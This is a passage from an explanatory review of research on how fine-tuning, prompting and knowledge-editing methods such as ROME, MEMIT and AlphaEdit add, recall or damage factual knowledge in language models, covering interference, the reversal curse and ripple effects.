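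Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the damage. The first is that the model copies a behaviour. Each unfamiliar example trains it to give an answer it hasn't already learned, so it becomes more likely to answer without using what it has learned. Gekhman and colleagues had favoured this explanation because the damage spread to types of fact absent from training. For instance, learning where places are located could increase errors about who founded a company. The second explanation is that the weights have limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The third is interference. The network represents similar names in similar ways, so storing a fact about one also changes the model's output for the others.

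To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the smallest Qwen model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The question, the possible answers and the training procedure were the same for both kinds. Both kinds of name should cause similar damage if it came from copied behaviour, since the model knew neither. If the damage came from a lack of capacity, it should grow with the number of facts for both kinds.

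The model learned every invented fact in both conditions, but only the name-like places substantially reduced its accuracy on real places. Accuracy fell by several points even when there were few name-like places, and by 39 points when there were a million. Random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every size up to a million. The type of answer made little difference. When invented country names or codes replaced the real countries as answers, the drop was still 38–41 points for name-like places and 4 for identifiers.

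Random identifiers differ from names in ways other than their similarity to real places. For example, a model might treat them as a separate task. Kaplan and colleagues therefore made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. They trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity here is the average cosine similarity to real cities, measured in the network's last layer before any training on these facts. A value of 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

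| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

The loss rises steadily with similarity, as interference predicts. Kaplan and colleagues also derive this pattern from a simplified model of memory in which a single matrix links a vector for each name to a vector for each answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of a possible answer to an old question by

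change = η × A × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate, A measures how strongly the step favours that answer over the alternatives, and k_new · k_old is the overlap between the vectors of the two names. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece thus also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between Bergadena and Milan. One step changes little. Over thousands of facts the changes accumulate, and once the score of Greece passes that of Italy, the model gives the wrong country for Milan. Facts whose correct answer had only a narrow lead should go first, which fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts. The derivation predicts which conditions cause more forgetting but not how much.

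This is strong evidence for interference in one relation and one small model, but weaker evidence about the role of capacity. Identifying one of 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such answers take up about one megabyte, very little for a model with 1.5 billion weights. A model much closer to its limit might lose old facts because it lacks the capacity to keep them.

### Confident answers about things the model never knew

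The interference test counts only errors on questions that the model could answer before, so it does not rule out copied behaviour on other questions. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that models often cannot answer. They split the responses in an ordinary chat training set into separate claims and questioned Qwen 3 4B to find out which claims it could recall. Then they trained copies of the model on versions of the responses that differed in their share of familiar claims. Every version had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

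When asked for short biographies of 500 people, the copy trained only on familiar claims declined 214 times, the copy trained on an even mixture declined 13 times, and the copy trained only on unfamiliar claims declined 4 times. Training on unfamiliar claims thus seems to make a model less likely to decline. Evidence from Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the first copy's claims and about 39% of those from the other two. However, the first copy made fewer supported claims in total, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the copy trained on the even mixture. Familiarity was not the only difference between the training sets, since the responses in the all-familiar set also contained more claims on average.

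Interference can therefore cause wrong answers about places the model used to get right, while copied behaviour also leads it to answer questions about people it never learned about.

Some of this overconfidence appears before any fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with six attributes each, including birthplace and employer. Given an unfamiliar name, a well-calibrated model would assign each possible birthplace a probability that matched how common it was. The models did this early in training, but as soon as they began to learn facts about individuals, they also made confident wrong predictions about people who weren't in the training data. They were less confident about these people than about those in the training data, so their confidence still gave some indication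 of whether they had been trained on a person.

Zucchet and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on new people is harder because it first has to undo confident wrong predictions. In the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning, the models lost much of what they knew about the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Mixing the original biographies back in reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial drop.

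The order of events was different in the question-answering experiments, where the damage appeared as the model learned the new facts. One possible reason is that the model already knew half of the facts in Kaplan and colleagues' training examples well. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that old facts are safe just because the model has not yet learned the new ones.

### Lost facts and failed recall

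When a fine-tuned model gets an old fact wrong, the fact may still be in its weights. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, compared models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts with models fine-tuned on familiar ones. After full training on EntityQuestions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 24.8% of the test questions correctly when the training facts were unfamiliar and 38.5% when they were familiar. The researchers also tried prompts that contained solved examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. In one comparison using these prompts, the scores rose to 39.0% and 42.2%, and the gap shrank from 13.7 points to 3.2. The prompts did not contain the answers, so much of the original gap must have been in recall. Gong and colleagues did not track individual facts from before fine-tuning to after it, so their result does not show what share of forgotten facts a better prompt can recover.

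*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests how recall might fail. A network's attention layers determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next prediction. After training on unfamiliar facts about invented people, models gave less weight to the person's name in a question and more to the words around it. Accuracy fell along with attention to the name, and it fell by more than half on facts of the same type as the new ones, such as a person's university subject.

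The damage also depended more on wording than on meaning. Dang and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task that contained new facts, then tested them on variants of the task about facts they already knew. Scores fell by 16.6 points on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on variants with the same meaning but different wording. This resembles the result with invented places, whose names interfered with real place names because the two shared pieces.

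Other evidence suggests a cause outside attention. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable during fine-tuning, and they reproduced the sudden loss of old facts in a toy network with no attention layers. They attribute the loss to the feed-forward layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge. These findings do not necessarily conflict with the evidence for attention, since attention depends on the output of earlier feed-forward layers and can shift when those layers change. But Dang and colleagues also tested a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state. Errors on real-world questions fell even though attention to the names in them dropped further, so weaker attention to names cannot be the whole explanation.

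### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Early stopping is the easiest protection, and it worked for PaLM 2-S, but it leaves most of the new facts unlearned. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", which doesn't teach the model those facts either. Accuracy on the questions the model then answered was 61.8% and did not fall with longer training. However, the model answered only 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for ordinary training.

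Repeating old facts also helps. In a second experiment by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right code for 43 of the gene-related terms before training, but got 24 of them wrong at some point during training. Averaged over training, terms in the training data went wrong at about a tenth of the rate of those left out. Latent knowledge gave no detectable protection, though with only 43 facts a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Dang and colleagues found that timing matters too. When familiar facts made up a fifth of the training data and came at the end, models did almost as well on old facts as models trained only on familiar facts. Shuffling the same familiar facts in with the rest of the data worked less well. Putting them at the end even helped with types of fact they did not include, which suggests that it does more than refresh particular answers.

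A developer cannot repeat everything a model knows, however. Kaplan and colleagues therefore tested *self-distillation*, which uses an earlier copy of the model as a reference. They first trained the model for one epoch on familiar facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. Training then continued on familiar and unfamiliar facts together, with a penalty for drifting from the saved copy:

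L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_distill = average of τ² × KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

L is the quantity that training minimizes, and L_task is the usual penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. At each token position in the training examples, p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the saved copy and the current model assign to every possible next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two match and grows as they become less alike. λ sets the weight of the KL penalty, and τ adjusts the probabilities before they are compared. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5, a value of τ that gives extra weight to the most probable tokens.

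For a question about Bergadena, the first penalty pushes the model towards the answer "Greece", while the second, the drift penalty, discourages it from changing its other predictions more than necessary. The drift penalty protected the held-out facts even though it doesn't involve them. The table shows results for the smallest Qwen model. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

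| Training method | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, no new facts | not applicable | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, accuracy on old facts ended about 2 points below its 93% peak, compared with 15 points without it, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights helped much less, leaving accuracy on old facts at 81–83%. In another test, the model learned 10,000 name-like places. Limiting the self-distillation penalty to the saved copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position cut the accuracy loss from about 10 points to 3, while limiting it to 76 random tokens had no effect. The interference therefore seems to happen among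 plausible wrong answers, which may explain why limiting weight changes, which doesn't target those answers, helped less.

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. This could suit a developer who wants to change a model's style or format without adding facts. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one of the four groups of those weights.

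Kaplan and colleagues also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. On 229 questions about familiar facts, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for training only the attention layers. Compared with the model's accuracy before training, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, or about six questions. The damage from everyday training data with few new facts may be much smaller than in experiments where half the examples are unfamiliar.

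## The same facts in the prompt and in fine-tuning data

Researchers give a model the same statements once as training data and once in the prompt, then ask the same questions to test whether fine-tuning itself makes a fact harder to use in new kinds of questions. They mostly test whether the model can use a fact in both directions (inferring "B is A" from "A is B") and reason with it, because the two routes differ most on these tasks.

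### The reversal curse

Much of this work follows an experiment by Berglund, Tong and colleagues in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Sentences about 30 of them always gave the name before the description, and sentences about another 30 always gave the description first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order used, making 3,600 training sentences. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model was right after fine-tuning on these sentences, and how often it was right when the statement was in its prompt instead.

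| Order in the statement | Fine-tuned, question in the same order | Fine-tuned, question in reverse | Statement in the prompt, question in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The 50% is low partly because the test required an exact match, which is harder for a description than for a name. On reversed questions, the fine-tuned model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Fine-tuning the smallest GPT-3 model on 40,000 sentences instead of 3,600 did not help.

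Berglund and colleagues tried the prompt version on four sizes of GPT-3, and all scored 97–100%, including the smallest, with 350 million weights. However, the prompt made the task easy by placing a single relevant statement directly before the question, along with three worked examples, so the model only had to copy the other half of the statement. After fine-tuning, it had to pick the right person from everyone in the training set. The experiment shows that models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two routes.

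The researchers offer a tentative explanation. A training step on "A is B" corrects the model's prediction of B after it has seen A. The step doesn't require the model to predict A from B, so it may not link them in that direction. When the statement is in the prompt, the model can use both halves as it answers and start from either. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this account with controlled experiments in which models had learned what it means to invert a relation but still failed on the untrained order. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

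*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some statements have no valid reverse. "The Tarn Street Lace Museum opened in 1974" does not mean that anything that opened in 1974 is the Tarn Street Lace Museum, and a model that answered as if it did would be wrong. A fair test needs descriptions that fit only one subject, as the descriptions of the invented celebrities were meant to.

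### Whole datasets in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made a more even comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on several datasets and also put each whole dataset in the prompt, so the model had to find the relevant facts among many others both times. For the largest datasets, however, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents repeated many facts and the model did worse with very long prompts.

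The researchers wrote most of the data in nonsense words so that the model could not use what it had learned in pretraining. The largest dataset started from 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their real properties and relations. The researchers replaced every noun, verb and adjective with an invented word, so that "dogs are mammals" might become "gruds are abmes". The facts therefore still fitted together as real facts do. They wrote 2,200 short articles in this vocabulary, which together contained every fact needed for the test. On the smaller datasets, they confirmed that the model scored at about chance without the documents.

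The test compared the probabilities the model gave to a correct statement and to false alternatives. In the largest dataset, false alternatives such as "gruds are zept" used properties that belonged to something else in the data, so the model could not find the answer just by recognising familiar phrases.

| Test | Example of the inference | Prompt compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity descriptions in reverse | From the name to the description, then back | Near ceiling, compared with near zero |
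| Comparisons in reverse | Femp are more dangerous than glon, so glon are less dangerous than femp | Somewhat better |
| Syllogisms | All glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Much better, though fine-tuning beat chance |
| Reversals in the largest dataset | Gruds are a type of abmes, so abmes include gruds | Better, though fine-tuning beat chance |
| Syllogisms in the largest dataset | Gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony | Better |
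| Categories for which the data gives only the parent category | A new kind of abmes is also rony | Hardly better |

The celebrity result makes fine-tuning look worse than it is. Each question had four possible names, so guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model failed to learn the reverse link, but it scored near zero, rather than near 25%, because it always preferred names it had learned to produce at the end of a sentence, whatever the question.

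Fine-tuning did produce some correct inferences, including above-chance accuracy on reversals in the largest dataset. Lampinen and colleagues think other facts helped with the reversals. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may not be able to reverse the sentence, but if it has also learned that eagles have wings, it has another way to connect eagles with birds. Fine-tuning also helped with some syllogisms, perhaps because "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" make "all X include Z" more likely through word association alone, though that shortcut fails for most kinds of syllogism.

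The advantage of the prompt also varied. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the larger model's accuracy from the prompt dropped considerably. A model may therefore use a fact in its prompt poorly, particularly if the model is weaker or the text is long and full of unfamiliar terms. All the models in the study came from one family, so the size of the gap may differ in other families.

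### Adding inferences to the training data

Since a model can often draw these conclusions from its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had one write them down and added them to the training data. The model rephrased and reversed individual sentences, and it also used the whole dataset to infer what followed from combining a document with the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data did about as well as putting the facts in the prompt on celebrity reversals, and often did better on the other tests. It even improved answers to simple rephrasings of facts already in the data.

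The added sentences all followed from the original documents, so they contained no new information about the invented world. The weights can therefore hold these facts in a form that supports reversal and deduction. But adding inferences also makes the test easier, since a reversed question may now match a sentence in the training data. This matters to someone who wants to know what a model can infer from "A is B" alone, though not to a developer who wants correct answers.

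*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when training fixes the reversal curse. The researchers used masking, which hides part of a sentence and trains the model to fill it in. Ordinary training left accuracy on reversed celebrity descriptions near zero, while masking raised it to 45.0% in Gemma 3 4B and to 86.4% in BERT-Large, an older type of model that reads text in both directions. When the researchers never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets in this test, so the models had to be trained to predict that entity before they could answer in reverse.

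The two directions also remained far apart in the network's internal representations. In the models that combined masking with ordinary next-token training, a linear classifier given the difference between two facts' representations could not tell whether the facts were reverses of each other or unrelated. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though there might be a nonlinear link that their classifier could not detect. If they are right, a correct answer in one direction is weak evidence that the model will be right in the other, even after this kind of training.

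### Fine-tuning and retrieval on the same news

Nonsense words make experiments easier to control, but a company is more likely to want a model to learn about recent events. Yang and colleagues followed Ovadia and colleagues in comparing fine-tuning with retrieval, using multi-hop questions about events of 2024. The raw text for fine-tuning and the retrieval collection both came from Wikipedia's descriptions of those events.

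The order already described for Llama2-7B held in all three models tested. Without new information, the models scored 28–33%. Fine-tuning on the raw text raised this to 32–39%, retrieval to 65–75%, and fine-tuning on question-answer pairs to 81–88%.

The experiment cannot fully explain this order. Yang and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the attention layers, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that a small model learned almost no new facts when only its attention layers changed. Training other parts of the network on the same raw text might have raised the score. The models trained on question-answer pairs also had a new output layer for choosing among options, whereas the researchers scored the other models by the probability of each option's letter.

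Results on QASC, an older multi-hop science test with eight answer options, suggest that practice with the test format contributed a great deal. Fine-tuning on science sentences changed accuracy by about 2 points at most, while training on QASC's own questions raised accuracy on held-out questions from 34–46% to 78–87%. The held-out questions probably required many facts that the training questions did not cover, so the models must have gained something other than facts. Training a model on questions about different events and then giving it the 2024 test would show how much of the 81–88% came from practice.

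### The argument that format explains the gap

Fine-tuning can produce scores of both 32% and 81%, so perhaps researchers should stop treating it as a single route. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) argue this in *From Style to Facts*, using about 4,000 experiments on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. At one extreme, they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in ten different tones, such as formal or sarcastic, and another model matched 96.3% of the replies to the right tone. At the other, they fine-tuned it on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, and it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. Both experiments used LoRA for 40 epochs.

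Zhao and colleagues object to developers' common explanation for such results, that fine-tuning is good for style and bad for facts. They argue that the two tasks also differ in how much the model has to learn, the kind of information, how the training data presents it and how closely the test resembles that data. They varied each of these separately, with about 10,000 characters of training text for every fact.

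The format of the training data made a large difference. Question-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every kind of test except reasoning, while Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst formats. Models trained on question-answer pairs were even better than models trained on articles at filling in a missing passage in an article. Similarity between training and test can't easily explain this, since the articles were more similar to that test.

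Models also learned numbers less reliably than categories. The fine-tuned models nearly always got a number's order of magnitude right, and a typical error was to give 912 as the number of donors to a campaign that had 578. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, although the amount of training data grew in proportion. It made no clear difference whether the facts were about the real world or about a character the model was supposed to play. The Wikipedia experiment combined several of the harder conditions, since it presented hundreds of facts, many of them numbers, in articles but tested them with questions. A researcher who ran only that experiment could easily attribute the effects of all these conditions to the route.

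This convincingly explains failures on direct questions, but it explains failures in reasoning less well. Zhao and colleagues found that models did poorly when they had to use a fact as an intermediate step, even after training on worked examples that used the facts this way. Training on those examples gave the best reasoning scores of any format, but the scores were still low, and it made direct recall worse.

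The size of that remaining gap is uncertain. The researchers kept only test questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five with the facts in its prompt. This ensured that every question was answerable, but it also favored questions that models answer well when the facts are in the prompt. Some of the reasoning questions may also be answerable without the fact. One asks how many members of parliament a diplomat might aim to meet. The relevant fact is that an invented diplomat met 107, but a model could give a sensible estimate without knowing that.

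### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

Jang and colleagues isolated one part of the format effect in October 2026. As described earlier, their small model could give new capitals in list form only if it had first been trained on other forms of request. It gave the new capitals in list form 90.0% of the time when those requests involved currencies instead of capitals, and 63.9% of the time when they involved capitals matched to the wrong countries. A copy trained without those requests stayed at 0% even after four times as much training on the plain statements.

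The last words before the answer were especially important. In a version of the experiment that taught five kinds of fact together, the copy trained only on statements gave 0.2% of capitals correctly when the list-form request ended in a colon and 81.4% when it ended in "is", as the training sentences had. Jang and colleagues then copied the network's internal state just before the answer from a successful request into a failing one, which raised list-form accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. Copying the state from a failing request into a successful one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. States taken from questions about other countries worked nearly as well, so the copied states could not have supplied the answer, and the capitals must already have been in the weights.

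The model that had practised five forms still answered requests such as "X's capital is" correctly only 16.5% of the time. The main experiments used a model with 410 million weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model from a different family, could use the list form about 60% of the time without special practice, so modern assistants may have much less trouble with it.

Another way to separate the two kinds of learning is to teach a model facts before it knows what they mean. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless symbol. After the model had memorised 100 pairs for each of five relations, they trained it for one epoch on half of the pairs, rewritten as ordinary questions such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The model then answered 76% of questions correctly across ten new wordings for each relation.

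Memorising the pairs more thoroughly made this second stage more effective. In a test with books and their authors, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after 3 epochs of memorising the pairs and 98% after 10. With enough repetition, a single pair in the second stage was sufficient for about 75% accuracy. Repetition made the facts easier to use once the model learned what the symbol meant, although it is often blamed for making models inflexible.

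Wu and colleagues also gave the model the same facts in its prompt, and the better route depended on the question.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Memorise, then generalise | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed questions about mothers | 1% | 26% | 100% |
| Questions that combine two facts | 14% | 36% | 95% |

In the second row, ordinary fine-tuning means training on both relations without memorising the first one beforehand. The 26% on reversed questions also depended on training with reversed examples for other pairs. On direct questions, by contrast, the two-stage method gave the right answer a higher probability than the prompt did, and it separated relevant from irrelevant questions more clearly. When a fact was in the prompt, the model tended to repeat the name in that fact even if the question was about something else. The model was small, and larger ones may be better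 at ignoring irrelevant text.

### Facts that a model can state but not combine

Models can have trouble combining the facts they learn even when the training data consists of direct questions, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six open models facts from biomedical and academic databases in question form. One pair was that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos, without naming the gene.

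The models recalled 97–100% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5–18% of these chained questions. They correctly answered 77–98% of questions that asked what two items had in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. The answer to such a question was also the answer to the training questions about each item, so the model did not have to use it to look up something else.

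Dai and colleagues tested whether the missing step was in the weights by copying the network's representation of the first item in a question, such as "embryo", from one layer to another while the model answered. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. For Qwen2.5-7B on biomedical facts, it rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. The researchers chose the layers by checking which ones gave the right answer, so these figures are an upper limit on what the method can recover. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning first stores new facts in layers used for direct recall, and that the layers responsible for multi-step reasoning often cannot use them. Once the model answers its training questions correctly, further training has little error left to correct.

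They also turned this idea into a training method, which makes an item's representation in a middle layer more like the one in a deeper layer. The method improved chained answers in all four models they tried and nearly doubled accuracy in the Qwen model. The original scores may be somewhat too low, because embryos express many genes and several drugs could be valid answers to the example question, but that would not explain why moving a representation inside the network helps so much.

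Whether new facts connect with old ones may also depend on how pretraining stored the old ones. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (October 2026), Mehri and Schütze fine-tuned 11 open models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, on arbitrary labels that followed a hidden rule. For example, the label might be "crab" for every place in Europe and "zebra" for every place in Asia. The models learned to label Paris "crab" without being told that the label depended on the continent. Mehri and Schütze tested whether they would also label Munich "crab".

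Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but success on new subjects varied widely across 70 such rules. The best predictor of success was how well a linear classifier could read the underlying fact, such as a place's continent, from the model's internal representation of the place before fine-tuning. This measure's correlation with success was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The model's accuracy in stating the underlying facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63–0.74.

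The correlation was still 0.70–0.82 after Mehri and Schütze adjusted for accuracy, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. A model may therefore learn two facts in pretraining and state them equally well, yet be able to build on only one of them. The study did not manipulate how the models stored facts, so it can't show that linear storage is the cause. It also did not test reversals or compare facts learned in fine-tuning with facts given in the prompt.

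### How much of the gap belongs to the route

For direct questions, most of the difference between the prompt and fine-tuning comes from how the facts are presented. Whether a small model could give new capitals in list form depended only on its earlier practice, and suitable training could work better than putting the facts in the prompt. It is therefore hard to predict how well a model will answer a direct question about a fact it learned by fine-tuning without knowing how the training data worded that fact.

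A capable model can often answer reversed and combined questions after reading each fact once in its prompt, whereas fine-tuning usually requires extra training text that spells out the inference or a change to the training method. Lampinen and colleagues supplied such text, but the work this takes grows quickly with the number of facts. If the owner of the lace museum has 3,000 facts about the collection, there are at most 3,000 simple reversals to write, but about 4.5 million possible pairs (3,000 × 2,999 / 2). Most of those pairs contain unrelated facts, but a person or a model still has to search the data for the related ones. With the facts in the prompt, the model only needs to find the connections relevant to the question.

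The prompt has this advantage only while the facts fit in it. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) derives mathematical limits on what each route can contribute. If all the text fits in the input and the model retains it, fine-tuning can improve on the prompt only as far as the model fails to use what it has read. If the text is too long for the input, the prompt contains only part of the information, and fine-tuning can do better. These limits are consistent with the results on the DeepMind datasets, where fine-tuning on added inferences often beat the prompt. The documents supported those inferences, but the model did not always make them when it had to answer immediately.

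The route therefore has some predictive value of its own, mainly when a question uses the fact in a way the training data does not. If the museum's training data contains the fact only as "The Tarn Street Lace Museum's founder was Edith Marlow", a fine-tuned model will probably fail when a visitor asks which museum Edith Marlow founded, but a model given the same sentence in a short prompt will probably answer correctly. An auditor who finds the fact stated in both directions in the training data has much less reason to expect a difference between the routes.

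## Knowledge editing and a test of twelve ways to update medical facts

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly to correct a fact, so a developer doesn't have to write training data for it or keep a document in every prompt. For example, an edit could change the lace museum's opening year from 1947 to 1974. How reliably the model gives the corrected year depends on the editing method, how the question is asked and how many other edits the model receives.

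### How ROME changes one fact

Most direct editing builds on *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They first looked for the part of the network that recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, unfinished sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the numbers that represent the subject. Over 1,000 statements, this lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the network's internal states to their noise-free values, one at a time. Restoring only the state after layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Further tests traced most of this effect to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

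Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix W in such a layer as a memory. The matrix receives a vector k, the *key*, which represents the subject, and produces a vector Wk, the *value*, which carries the subject's attributes. An edit takes three steps:

- To find the museum's key, ROME records the input to W at the last token of the museum's name, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
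- To find a new value v, it searches for an output vector that makes the model complete "The Tarn Street Lace Museum opened in" with "1974". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "The Tarn Street Lace Museum is a".
- It then changes W so that the key k produces the value v.

In the simplest case, the smallest change to W that does this is

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

where v − Wk is the correction that the museum's value needs, and kᵀ is k written as a row. Multiplying Δ by k gives exactly that correction. Multiplying it by the key q of some other subject gives

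Δq = (v − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k)

so every other key that overlaps with k receives part of the correction too. Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each and that W returns every key unchanged. The lace museum's key is (1, 0), and the edit should change its value from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a correction of (−1, 1).

| Subject | Key | Overlap with the lace museum | Value before | Value after |
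|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lace museum | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Clock museum | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
| Railway station | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Correcting the lace museum's value also changes the clock museum's value by 60% of the correction. The station's value stays the same because its key is at right angles to the lace museum's. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause the same kind of damage when names overlap.

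ROME's full formula reduces this side effect:

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that the layer usually receives. It shifts the change away from heavily used directions. The simple formula is the case where C is the identity matrix.

This works well for single edits. Meng and colleagues introduced CounterFact, a set of false statements for testing edits, and used 2,000 of them to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the statements and 99.1% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, which should have kept the original answer, that answer remained more probable 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced this figure to 10.3%. The scoring is lenient because the new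 answer only has to be more probable than the old one, not the model's top choice.

### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which calculates one joint update for up to thousands of facts and spreads it over several layers. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, which restricts each update to directions that a sample of existing keys does not use, so the values of those keys stay the same.

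In the two-number example, if AlphaEdit protects the clock museum's key, it can change W only along the direction at right angles to that key, (0.8, −0.6). An exact edit of the lace museum then leaves the clock museum's value unchanged but moves the station's value, which the simple formula did not affect, from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). A real layer has thousands of dimensions and so has far more room. Even so, the guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it is approximate because AlphaEdit also treats rarely used directions as free. In Fang and colleagues' tests, 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight LLaMA3 lowered the score for neighbouring facts from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

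Spreading an edit over several layers introduces another inaccuracy. MEMIT calculates the desired correction at the last edited layer and assigns each earlier layer a share of it. This relies on the assumption that a change made at an early layer still points in the same direction when it reaches the last one. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in LLaMA3, where MEMIT edits layers 4 to 8. The cosine similarity between the change made at layer 4 and its effect at layer 8 was only 0.34. The changes still helped on average, but those made at the earliest layers helped least.

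### Facts that should change along with the edited one

Changing the museum's opening year from 1947 to 1974 should also change the year of its fiftieth anniversary. Researchers call such consequences *ripple effects*, and edits often fail to produce them. Meng and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that ROME's edits work in one direction, so changing both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and its reverse takes two edits. This may be because a question such as "Which museum opened in 1974?" doesn't contain the museum's name, so the network doesn't produce the key that the edit altered.

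An edit can also lead to new errors. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, which the edit did not imply.

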